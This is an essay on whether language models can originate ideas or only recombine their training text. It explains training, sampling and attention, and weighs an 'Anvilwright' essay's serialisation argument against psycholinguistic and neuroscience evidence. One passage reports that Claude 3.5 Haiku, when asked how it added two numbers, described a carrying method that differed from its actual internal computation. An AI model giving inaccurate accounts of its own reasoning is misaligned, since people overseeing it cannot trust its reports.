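# Can a language model originate ideas, or only recombine what people have written?

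## How a language model learns from text, and what counts as originating an idea

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write text of its own. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Because a model starts by learning from what people have written, critics and defenders disagree about whether it can come up with an idea or only rearrange ideas in its training text. They disagree partly about how the programs work and partly about what "originate" means, and these two questions are easy to confuse.

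### Predicting the next token

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, before a model can process it. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, says there are usually one to three tokens per word. In Rothschild's simple example of the model's task, the model receives "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy" and has to predict what comes next.

The model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this example, only four tokens can follow "The kettle began to", which keeps the sums small. The figures are invented.

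| Next token | Model's probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whistle | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| boil | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| sing | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| hum | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

(Temperature is a setting that matters only when the model writes; more on it shortly.)

These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its neural network. A large model has billions of them. At the start of training the weights are roughly random, so the predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text and computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token was "boil", the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.2. If it was "hum", the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. An algorithm then shifts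 the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks, explains that the network learns the features it uses during training and that programmers do not code them by hand.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context changes from one use to the next, and includes the user's request (the prompt), the conversation so far and any accompanying documents. Most current models process the context with attention, an operation that draws information from other positions in the text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) likens the context to a limited working memory and contrasts it with the weights, which hold a lossy and biased compression of the training data. Products often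 store other information, such as notes about a user, but it reaches the model only when software copies it into the context. To find the origin of anything a model writes, we therefore have to look at both its training and the context. If an idea was already in the prompt, the model does not get credit for originating it.

To write text with a language model, software picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. The temperature setting, T, controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With the same weights, a model that nearly always has the kettle whistle or boil at a low temperature will fairly often have it hum at a high one. This is why Lin insists on distinguishing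 the distribution a model has learned from the samples people happen to see. Bland output is weak evidence that a model has learned only the average of its training text, because blandness often comes from a low temperature or from later training that favoured safe phrasing.

A model assigns a probability to a whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. It can therefore give a reasonable probability to a sentence that nobody has written, and it routinely produces such sentences. Models do sometimes reproduce training text word for word, especially boilerplate and famous passages. But Rothschild points out that there is not enough text in the world for a model to answer most requests by copying a stored exchange, and Lin describes most output as a recombination of patterns from many sources. The fact that a sentence is new does not settle whether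 it expresses a new idea.

### Training beyond human text

Everything so far describes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but is not yet a good assistant.

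Developers then train the model further, partly by the same method on examples that people have chosen to show what a good answer looks like. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect human preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic test of whether the answer is right or the code runs.

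Reinforcement learning changes what the model learns from. In pre-training, the correct next token is always the one in the training text. With reinforcement learning, the model can learn from a successful attempt that nobody had written before, as long as there is some way to recognise success. Suppose a model tries a problem a thousand times and three attempts work. Training then strengthens whatever led to those three attempts, which the model wrote itself. It is still an open question how far this takes a model from where pre-training left it. But Lin notes that reinforcement learning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate layer on top.

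The leading models of 2026 have had both kinds of training, and their training data no longer comes only from people. In the system card (a technical document published at release) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the AI company Anthropic lists public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The card also discusses problems in the environments used for reinforcement learning.

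Leading models also tend to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps become part of the context, so the model can build on them. Many models also use tools: software treats part of the output as a command, perhaps to search a database or run a program, and adds the result to the context. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a system that connected an existing language model to public genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Among the most advanced examples is Claude Fable 5.2, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, can run loosely specified engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents.

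The question of whether a language model can originate ideas could be about a base model, the same model after reinforcement learning, or a whole system with tools and outside tests. Even a sound argument that a base model cannot originate ideas may not apply to the whole system.

### What makes an idea new, and what makes it count

Psychologists who study creativity mostly use what they call the standard definition, which says that a creative product is both new and valuable. Kim and Runco report in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that this definition is widely accepted but has proved hard to turn into a numerical score.

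Novelty alone is not enough to make something a good idea. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats an example from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick, that "7,363,474" is an original answer to the question of what 12 + 12 makes. The answer is new but wrong, and random text has a similar defect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens, so a program that picks twenty tokens at random will almost certainly produce a string that is both new and meaningless. A language model at an extremely high temperature comes close to doing this, because the setting makes the probabilities of all tokens nearly equal. Kant recognised the problem in 1790, when he remarked that there can be "original nonsense", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) treats as a forerunner of the standard definition of creativity.

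Some philosophers dispute the value condition because they think a new instrument of torture could be creative without being good in any way. Judgements of value also change over time. *Criterial Problems* recalls that Ernest Meissonier won prizes and prestigious commissions in the nineteenth century while Vincent van Gogh died poor and unknown, and their reputations have since reversed. Such changes are a real difficulty for judging poems and paintings. They are less of a problem where a checker, meaning anything outside the model that tests its output, can settle whether a proof is valid or a program works, though even a valid proof may interest no one.

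"New" is ambiguous too. The philosopher Margaret Boden separated two senses that people often confuse. An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is valuable, surprising and new to the person who has it. It is H-creative (for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl has still done something imaginative. Boden adds that the case is weaker if an adult had been steering the conversation and had already mentioned one or more of the key ideas. This matters for chatbots because a user can steer one towards a clever answer in the same way.

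For people, P-creativity is the more basic notion, because whatever is new to history must also be new to the person who thought of it. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of "new to the model" is "absent from its training text and its prompt". The training text of a leading model covers a large share of everything that people have published, so an idea that is new to the model will often be new to history as well. Exceptions include ideas that somebody had but never wrote down, or published only after developers had collected the training text. Among humans, independent discovery counts as creative. Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz had got there first, since Newton did not copy it. By the same standard, a model originates an idea if it produces a worthwhile one that was in neither its training text nor its prompt, though it is hard to show that an idea was absent from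 trillions of tokens.

Boden's other distinction is about how a new idea relates to the old ones, and it matters more for the word "recombine". She describes three kinds of creativity:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds something new inside an existing style of thought, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar had always allowed a writer to pile up adjectives like that.
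- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules of the space, so that people can think what they previously could not. Nikolai Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, the one about parallel lines, and arrived at geometries that had been impossible under the old rules.

Even combinational creativity requires some intelligible link between the ideas for people to value the result, which is why Boden distinguishes it from shaking marbles in a bag. Finding such links takes a rich store of knowledge and many ways of moving around in it. Critics who say that a model "only recombines" could mean that it combines ideas at random, or that it finds intelligible links between them, as Bohr did. It would be strange to call the second a failure. They could also mean that the model never changes the rules of a conceptual space, which is a much more serious criticism unless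 changing the rules turns out to be recombination as well.

People sometimes also take originating an idea to mean deserving credit for it. Several philosophers hold that only an agent can be creative. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but we don't call it creative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that agency may be the last condition left for computers to meet. Someone could accept that creativity requires agency and still think a model had produced a valuable idea that no human had thought of.

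### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The dispute is much older than language models. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers against exaggerated hopes for the engine, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

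Turing (1950) gave Lovelace several replies, some stronger than others, in the paper that proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. He first agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had described the machines she knew, and that nothing in her remark ruled out a machine that learns. He then pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If some such machine could originate things, then in a sense Babbage's could too. The argument is neat, but it depends on whether any digital machine can originate things.

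Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never do anything "really new", and asked who could be certain that their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. To the objection that machines never surprise anyone, he replied that they often surprised him. He expected critics to attribute this to a creative act in his own mind, and did not think he could silence them. But he rejected the assumption that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, there would be no merit in working out what follows from things already known. It is false, and much of mathematics consists of working out such consequences.

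Near the end of his paper, Turing proposed building a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had tried this on a small scale, by his own account without real success. He also saw that rewards carry very little information, so a teacher would need another channel, such as a language, to convey most of the content. Modern developers divide training in a similar way. Text supplies most of what a model knows, and reinforcement learning then improves how the model uses that knowledge.

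Lovelace's wording fits a language model badly, since nobody tells the model step by step what to write. The doubt now rests on the training text rather than the programmer's instructions. According to its most ambitious current version, the serialisation argument, text has already lost the structure of the thinking behind it, so a program that learns from text lacks what it would need to originate ideas.

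## The argument that writing flattens thought beyond recovery

An undated essay on the Anvilwright website, *a compression of a compression*, sets out the serialisation argument in full. Its author had claimed in an earlier post that a language model recombines and doesn't originate, and wrote the essay to explain why.

The essay starts from a familiar experience. A thought feels whole, with all its parts present together, and then comes out thinner when the person tries to say it or write it down. The essayist doesn't blame a small vocabulary or poor explaining. The trouble, on this view, is that a thought is a graph and a sentence is a line. (A graph, in the mathematician's sense, is a set of things with links between them, like a family tree or a map of a metro system.) The argument then runs as follows:

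1. Thinking holds many relations at once. A chess player can feel that a position is dangerous before naming a single threat, and that feeling has a structure that isn't a list.
2. Speech and writing are serial. Nobody can say two words at the same moment, so anyone who wants to share a thought has to put its parts into a sequence.
3. This serialisation is many-to-one: different thoughts can end up as the same sentence. Nobody who has only the sentence can work out which thought it came from.
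4. A language model learns from the sentences. The thoughts never left the writers' heads, so neither a bigger model nor more training can bring them back.
5. The model can therefore build a structure that plausibly fits a sentence, but never the writer's own.
6. So the model reconstructs and does not originate.

The title refers to steps 2 and 4. Writers compress their thoughts into text, and training compresses the text into a model.

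The essayist is right that the output of a many-to-one process isn't enough to recover the input. If I tell you only that two whole numbers add up to 7, you can't work out whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. Similarly, suppose two engineers each write "The bridge isn't safe", one thinking of rust in the cables and the other of lorries heavier than the designers allowed for. You can't tell from that sentence which reason each had in mind, but the next sentence may mention rust. By saying that the structure was gone before the data existed, the essayist too quickly rules out the possibility that many texts together can reveal what one sentence leaves out.

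### What the essayist concedes, and the missing premise

The essayist doesn't think a large language model (LLM) is a mere mimic, and one heading reads "The LLM isn't a parrot." The essayist argues that attention relates all the tokens in the context to one another at once, so the inside of a model looks more like a graph than a line. (Strictly, in most models that write text, each position draws only on itself and earlier ones.) The essayist also accepts experiments in which researchers found a model representing a rhyme word before it wrote the line leading up to it. In the essayist's view, a model does rebuild a graph from the text, but it can't rebuild the one in the writer's head.

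The essayist takes no position on whether models understand anything or are conscious, since the argument is supposed to be only about the information lost in writing. The argument also doesn't require a thought to be complete before the thinker speaks, because different half-formed thoughts can lead to the same words even if people partly work out what they think by saying it.

These concessions make steps 1 to 5 harder to dismiss, but they leave step 6 without support. Step 5 is that a model can't recover what a particular writer had in mind, which is a separate issue from originality, the subject of step 6. The essayist says that no intelligence can get back from the line to the graph, and that includes human readers. A student who reads Darwin can't recover exactly what Darwin was thinking. The student builds a plausible structure out of the text and whatever they already know, and nobody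 concludes from this that the student will never have a new idea. Imperfect recovery can even lead to something new, because a structure that fits the sentence but wasn't the writer's might be one that nobody has had before.

The essay contains a partial answer to this. A model picks the most probable structure given everything else it has read, and the most probable reading of a sentence is usually the conventional one. That's a fair reason to expect few new ideas from misreadings, though it doesn't rule them out. But it describes how a model interprets somebody else's sentence, so it's much weaker evidence about a model working on a problem that no text answers.

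To get from step 5 to step 6, the argument needs another premise. The essayist supplies one almost in passing, by saying that a model doesn't originate a graph of its own "coupled to a world". The premise is presumably that only something in contact with the world can originate a structure. That may be true, but it's a claim about where ideas come from, and nothing about lines and graphs supports it. Someone who accepted it could argue directly that models don't originate ideas, without mentioning serialisation. The essayist does something close to this when discussing decisions, where the stronger objection to relying on a model is that the model has nothing at stake.

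### How speakers put their thoughts in order

The essayist supports step 2 with the work of the Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt. In *Speaking*, Levelt (1989) divides speech production into stages. The speaker first decides what to get across, then selects the information to express and puts it in order. This produces what Levelt calls a preverbal message, which has conceptual content but no words yet. The speaker then finds words, builds a grammatical structure around them and works out how they should sound. Finally, the speaker uses the muscles of the chest, throat and mouth to say the sentence.

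Slips of the tongue are part of the evidence for separate stages. Levelt discusses a student who, when an interviewer asked about *Othello*, began to say that he didn't know "the way" well enough, then corrected it to "play". He probably hadn't been thinking about a way. "Way" looks like a blend of the sounds of "well" and "play", which suggests that he had already chosen both words and made the mistake while retrieving their sounds.

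The essay's summary of Levelt's model gets the order slightly wrong. In a footnote, the essayist says that the speaker assembles the preverbal message and then linearises it. For Levelt, deciding what to say first and what to say next is part of preparing the message. Levelt (1982), in *Linearization in Describing Spatial Networks*, calls this a non-linguistic process and points out that people also do it when they walk through a museum. This makes some difference to the argument, because the essayist pictures language flattening a finished thought, whereas in Levelt's model the thinker has already ordered the material before choosing any words.

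Levelt studied this ordering by asking 53 people to describe 53 networks of coloured dots joined by horizontal and vertical lines. Each speaker described every network into a tape recorder, starting from a marked dot, so that a listener could draw it. Some networks were simple strings of dots, some branched and some contained loops. For one of the simpler branching networks, which had six dots, a typical speaker would start at grey, go up to red, turn left to pink and then blue, go back to red, and turn right to yellow and then green.

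The speakers were very systematic. Nobody broke off in the middle of an unbranched string. At the end of a branch, 33 of the 53 always jumped straight back to the junction, 16 always retraced the path dot by dot, and 4 did both. If they had passed several unfinished junctions, they nearly always went back to the most recent one. On a network that Levelt designed to test this, only 3 of the 33 jumpers ever departed from the rule, and none of the retracers did. Most speakers also preferred to describe a short branch before a long one, which means a jumper has to remember the junction for less time. Levelt explained that speakers follow these habits to limit how much they have to hold in short-term memory. He expected the same habits when people describe other things, and found that people who list their relatives go from parent to aunt or uncle to cousin, never straight from parent to cousin.

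This is good evidence that people have to impose an order on unordered material, and that doing so takes effort. Levelt's experiments also include an example of step 3. *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) reports that two-thirds of the speakers described a pattern as if following their own gaze across it, saying "up", "right" or "left". The other third described it as if they were walking or driving through it, so that "right" meant a right turn from the direction they had been heading. For the last move in one pattern, the first group said "left" and the second group said "right". A listener who hears only "left" and doesn't know which kind of speaker it is can't tell which way to draw the line.

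The missing meaning in this example is also easy to recover. The listener needs one extra piece of information, which the speaker could have given in a few words and which the listener can often infer from the rest of the description. A speaker who says "up" about a pattern lying flat on a table almost certainly means the direction of their gaze.

### Evidence that people can think without words

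The serialisation argument works only if the writer has something in mind besides the sentence, since otherwise the sentence would have nothing to lose. The best evidence for this comes from people with brain damage. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases of people who have lost most of their ability to use words and grammar. Some of them can still solve mathematical problems, make plans, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what somebody else believes. The researchers who tested them checked that they had lost language itself, not just the ability to hear or pronounce words.

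Brain imaging is consistent with this. A set of connected areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read, hear, speak or write sentences. It responds less to lists of unconnected words, and still less to lists of made-up words. It hardly responds when people do arithmetic or solve unfamiliar problems, which engage a different network. Reasoning about other people's minds engages a third. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that, at least in adult brains, there is no unequivocal evidence that any kind of thinking requires language. They are more cautious about childhood, where the evidence on whether language helps people develop certain abilities is complicated and controversial.

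Some linguists disagree. In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull replies that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. This argument draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, and does little to explain the evidence from the patients. But it could still be right about some thoughts. If a person couldn't have had a thought without the words, it's hard to say how much of it was lost in putting it into words.

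This evidence supports the idea that thoughts can exist before sentences, but it contradicts the essayist's statement that language is "the medium we think in". The essayist could drop that statement without much harm to the argument, which is simpler if thinking happens outside language. A more serious gap is that thinking without words isn't the same as thinking about everything at once. Arithmetic and planning, which some of these patients could still do, are, if anything, done step by step. Fedorenko and colleagues also think that several features of languages suit them to communication. If they're right, language should be fairly good at conveying what people most need to tell each other.

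The essayist cites another psychology paper to argue that text is a bad record of how people make decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which something changed people's behaviour or attitudes without their being able to report it. In one, by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The recording sped up before electric shocks but stayed calm for the snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same recording but knew it was just noise. Yet the two groups did not differ in how frightened of snakes they said they were.

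In another experiment, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion, but made them feel they had chosen to do so. The writers' opinions shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held their new opinion. People in the control group remembered their old opinions accurately.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own judgements, they mostly don't observe what caused them. They rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a judgement, so their explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Much of the long argument about how far this goes concerns an experiment in which people chose between pairs of stockings and then explained their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the sceptical readings of that case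 misidentify what introspection is supposed to detect.

If Nisbett and Wilson are even roughly right, a model that learns from people's explanations of their decisions will learn what sounds like a good reason, which may have little to do with how anyone decided. That would be worse than flattening, because the text would describe a process that didn't happen. But the problem is much bigger for writing that reports on the writer's own mind, such as a manager's account of why she hired someone, than for a mathematical proof. A proof may not show how the mathematician found the result, but it contains all the reasoning needed to establish the result, and other people can check it.

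### Is thinking as parallel as it feels?

Nisbett and Wilson's findings also give a reason to doubt step 1. The essayist believes that thoughts are present all at once mainly because they feel that way. If people are unreliable about how their minds work, they could be wrong about this too. The feeling that a whole idea is present might only be a feeling that its parts are available on demand. Someone can feel that they know a song without hearing every bar of it at once.

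Experiments on doing two things at once give some reason to think that part of conscious thinking is serial. Typically, a person hears a tone and presses one of two keys, then makes another choice about a shape that appears a fraction of a second after the tone. The closer together the tone and the shape are, the longer the second response takes. The usual explanation is that people can perceive both signals at once, but have to finish choosing one response before they start choosing the next. Practice can shrink the delay a great deal, so these experiments don't establish a fixed law of the mind.

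Another question is how much faster people think than talk. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper about brain-computer interfaces, reports that Zheng and Meister surveyed how quickly people process information in tasks involving typing, movement, perception or memory, and found that the rate was typically about 10 bits a second for all of them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figure counts only what affects the outcome of the task. In typing, for instance, the choice of key counts, but small differences in how hard it is pressed don't. A typist who produces ten characters a second, each carrying about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text, would be working at about this rate.

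This counts against one natural way of picturing the essayist's argument, in which speech is the bottleneck for a much broader flow of thought. If tasks that involve no speech run at about the same rate, speech may not be the narrowest point. Zheng and Meister joke that typing through a brain implant with a vast number of channels might be no faster than making a phone call. None of this shows that thinking is serial, because a huge amount of parallel activity in the brain could lie behind each of those bits. The chess player's sense of danger may well be an example.

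The same author's *a tool for thinking* raises another problem for step 1. It points out that people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, while a hard problem has many more parts. It says people can build a thought too big to hold in the head by putting the parts on a page and working on them one at a time. That seems right, and it counts against the first essay. No one's mind ever contained the whole of a long contract or a two-hundred-page proof at once. The writer had pieces of it in mind at different times, and the complete structure exists only on the page, where a language model can read it. The author would reply that the thinking still happened in the writer. But the first essay was about where the structure is, and in these cases a lot of it is in the text.

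### A line can hold a whole network

Even if the essayist is right about step 1 and thoughts are graphs, it doesn't follow that putting them in a line destroys them.

A network of five things, A to E, has ten possible links: AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD, BE, CD, CE and DE. We can write the network as a string by going through the pairs in that order and putting 1 where there is a link and 0 where there isn't. The string 1100100101 then means that A, B and C are all linked to each other, C is linked to D, and D is linked to E. Anyone who knows the order of the pairs can redraw the network exactly. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible networks, each with its own string, so this way of serialising a graph isn't many-to-one and loses no information. Computers also store every photograph and street map as a string of ones and zeros.

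The essayist might reply that the string loses the network's simultaneity because it gives the links one after another. That's true, but a reader can put the links back together. The essayist asked for the argument to be judged by where the information went, and here all of it went into the string.

Levelt's experiments support the same point for human speech. The mathematician R. H. Jeurissen proved that Levelt's model of the speakers who jump back to junctions can produce at least one complete description of every network of the kind used in the experiments, including those with loops. Levelt also built a matching model of a listener who draws the network from the description. A speaker can therefore put a two-dimensional network into a one-dimensional sequence of words, and a listener can recover it intact.

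What a line does impose is a cost. With n things there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so the list grows roughly with the square of the number of things. Here is how long it would take to answer yes or no for every link at 10 bits a second, if each answer carried a full bit:

| Things | Possible links | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 second |
| 10 | 45 | 4.5 seconds |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 8 minutes |
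| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 14 hours |

Most networks need much less description than this, because most of the possible links are absent and the speaker only has to mention the ones that exist. Levelt's six coloured dots had only five of the fifteen possible links. Still, someone with a rich enough set of ideas will run out of time or patience before describing every relation.

People also have much better tools than a list of ones and zeros. The simplest is to use a name twice. When Levelt's speakers went back to red, the listener could tell from the second mention of "red" that two branches met at the same dot. Pronouns do the same job with less effort. Grammar can connect words that are far apart. In "The dog that bit the man who owns the shop ran off", "dog" is the subject of "ran", although eight words separate them.

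Connectives such as "because", "unless" and "after" state relations that word order doesn't show. In one of Levelt's examples, "She married and became pregnant" suggests that the wedding came first, because listeners assume that speakers follow the order of events. "She became pregnant after she married" reverses the order, but "after" still shows which event came first. The choice between "a" and "the" also shows how things are connected. A speaker who says that you can reach an island by "an old ferryboat" is introducing the boat, while a speaker who says "the old ferryboat" is asking the listener to connect it with something they already know about, or can guess from knowing about small islands.

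Writing loses some of what speech has. Speakers use stress to mark what is new. Levelt reports an experiment by Gillian Brown and George Yule in which people describing diagrams stressed 87% of the expressions for things the listener had no way of knowing about, but at most 4% of those for things that had already come up. Apart from occasional italics, print keeps very little of this stress, and it doesn't keep gestures either. But these losses don't come from putting words in a line, since spoken words are in a line too.

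### What people leave out

When Levelt's speakers failed, it was usually because they left something out or chose an unexpected route. Loops were the hardest to describe. The speakers who retraced their steps gave incomplete descriptions of loops in 33% of cases, and the jumpers in 8%. Elsewhere, people who described their living rooms by looking along the walls sometimes forgot the furniture in the middle. Levelt could easily design patterns in which speakers would skip dots, for example by including parts that weren't connected to the rest.

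Chess, the essayist's own example, was the worst case. When people tried to explain the game to someone who didn't know it, Levelt found that their explanations were chaotic, and that the only method that seemed to work was to teach the listener while playing. This is probably the strongest support for the essay in all of Levelt's work. But it's evidence about people talking off the cuff. Complete written rules of chess exist, and people learn from them. Writers can go back and add what they forgot, and most of what a language model reads is writing. (Knowing the rules is of course a long way from sensing that a position is dangerous.)

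Speakers also leave things out on purpose. "Turn right at the church" implies that there's a road there, so the speaker doesn't mention it. In an experiment by Paula Brown and Gary Dell, people retold short stories, such as one in which a robber stabbed a man. They mentioned the weapon less often when it was a knife than when it was an ice pick, since a listener will assume a knife. These omissions do little harm to a model if it has learned about roads and stabbings from other texts. People also sometimes say more than they need to. When Thomas Pechmann asked adults to describe one object among several so that a listener could identify it, more than 60% of their descriptions contained more than the listener needed.

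A speaker's choice of words can also reveal something they never state. Ellen Francik and Herbert Clark found that people who want to know the time tend to ask "Do you have a watch?" if they can't see one, and "Do you know what time it is?" if they can. A listener who knows this habit can make a good guess about whether the speaker has seen a watch.

A defender of the essay would do better to give up the claim about lines and graphs and argue from omission instead. The argument would be that people leave out much of what produced an idea when they publish it. A paper contains the proof that worked, but usually not the ten attempts that failed or the hunch that made the author try an eleventh. Some of what's missing was never in words, like the chess player's unease or the feeling that a business deal is wrong, and the author couldn't have reported some of it correctly even if asked. The published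 text a model is trained on therefore contains a great many ideas and very little about how people came to have them. If having new ideas depends on the missing part, the model will be good at producing what looks like finished ideas and bad at finding new ones.

I think most people who find the original essay convincing are really responding to something like this.

This argument is better than the original because it doesn't depend on thoughts being parallel, and it fits the evidence from Levelt and from Nisbett and Wilson. But it makes the loss a matter of degree, since one writer may include what another leaves out. Scientists keep notebooks, programmers argue in public about why their first fixes didn't work, and *a tool for thinking* describes keeping files that record which paths failed and why. How much of this ends up in training text is an empirical question that facts about serial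 order can't answer.

The restated argument also requires that the model can't get the missing part elsewhere. That is plausible for a model that has only had pre-training, but less plausible after reinforcement learning, when the model has also learned from its own attempts. Chess is again an awkward example for the essayist, because programs that learned purely by playing against themselves can judge a position better than any human player, though no one ever described the feeling of danger to them. These programs aren't language models, and chess has the great advantage that the rules settle who has won, but a machine did acquire something that does the job of a grandmaster's intuition without anyone writing that intuition down.

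## The reply that a model has structure and plans of its own

A model that reads and writes one token at a time may still build an internal structure richer than a sequence of tokens. The Anvilwright essayist concedes this, but many other critics don't. They picture a program that picks one likely word after another, with nothing inside it that corresponds to where the sentence is going. The design of the network bears on whether that picture is right, and so do experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal state while it was writing. The results of those experiments conflict more than you would expect from the best-known one.

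### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. For every position in the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers called a vector. At the bottom of the stack, this vector represents little more than the token at that position. Each layer adds to it, and at the top the model uses it to predict the next token. Within a layer, one part called attention moves information between positions, and another part works on each position separately.

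Attention begins by computing three shorter vectors for each position, using three tables of weights that the network learned in training. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what it has to offer, and the value for what it will pass on. (These names are only a convenience, since nobody tells the network what to look for.)

The network then compares the query at one position with the keys at others. It multiplies the numbers in matching places and adds up the results, which gives a single score called the dot product. A high score means a good match. If the query and key vectors each contain d numbers, the weight that position i gives to position j is

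w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(q_i · k_m / √d) over all positions m from 1 to i

In this formula, exp(x) means e^x, with e about 2.718. The formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by √d stops the scores from becoming extreme just because the vectors are long. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum goes into the vector at position i.

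Suppose the text is "The kettle sang", each word is one token, and the model is processing "sang". Let d = 4 and the query for "sang" be (2, 0, 1, 0), using invented numbers.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 2) |
| kettle | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| sang | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

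The three exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives the weights. The weighted sum is 0.09 × (0, 2) + 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10), or about (6.7, 2.6). Most of this sum came from "kettle", so later layers can treat this "sang" as a whistle rather than a performance.

A real layer does this many times in parallel with different tables of weights, and each copy is called a head. Some heads are very specialised. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights that anyone can download. At the line break in the middle of a rhyming couplet, one head gave about 0.99 of its attention weight to the word that the next line had to rhyme with.

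In models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because the sum in the attention formula stops at position i, although people often describe attention as "all-to-all". "The" can draw only on itself, "kettle" can draw on "The" and itself, and "sang" can draw on all three, which makes six links instead of nine. Developers impose this limit because, in training, the network predicts the next token at every position of a text at once, and a position that could draw on later tokens would copy the answer.

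The state at a word therefore never changes in response to later words. In "The bat squeaked", the model processes "bat" without any evidence of whether it is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and it resolves the ambiguity at the position of "squeaked". Each prediction still takes the whole context into account, because the latest position can draw on everything before it.

### Parallel work inside the model

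*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a network with this design can do. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the two results together gave 95.

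When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The people in Nisbett and Wilson's review did much the same when they explained their own behaviour with a plausible theory of it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that help. If so, training on text produced a different method from the one the text usually describes.

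This supports the view that a model can relate many things at once, as the essayist says a thought does. We can't learn much from it about where the content comes from, since attention is just as useful for copying as for anything else. For example, a head that finds the right earlier word can help a model reproduce a passage it has just read.

### One token at a time, with the earlier work kept

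After adding a token to its text, a model can reuse its earlier computations instead of reprocessing all the words. Software stores the keys and values from every earlier position in every layer, and the new position draws on them.

A written token carries little information compared with the state behind it. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each token conveys at most about 17 bits. At each position, the model passes a vector of 8,192 numbers through 80 layers. Anything it computes along the way can influence later positions through the stored keys and values, even if it never appears in the text.

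The stored states don't contain any secret information, however. Anyone with the same model and the same text could compute them again. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, use this fact to argue that a model can't make a decision internally. They imagine asking a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors without saying which, and then asking what it chose. If it had really chosen, its probabilities for the answer would already have collapsed onto one option. They define a thought as hidden information that influences the output and isn't fixed by the visible text, and then point out that

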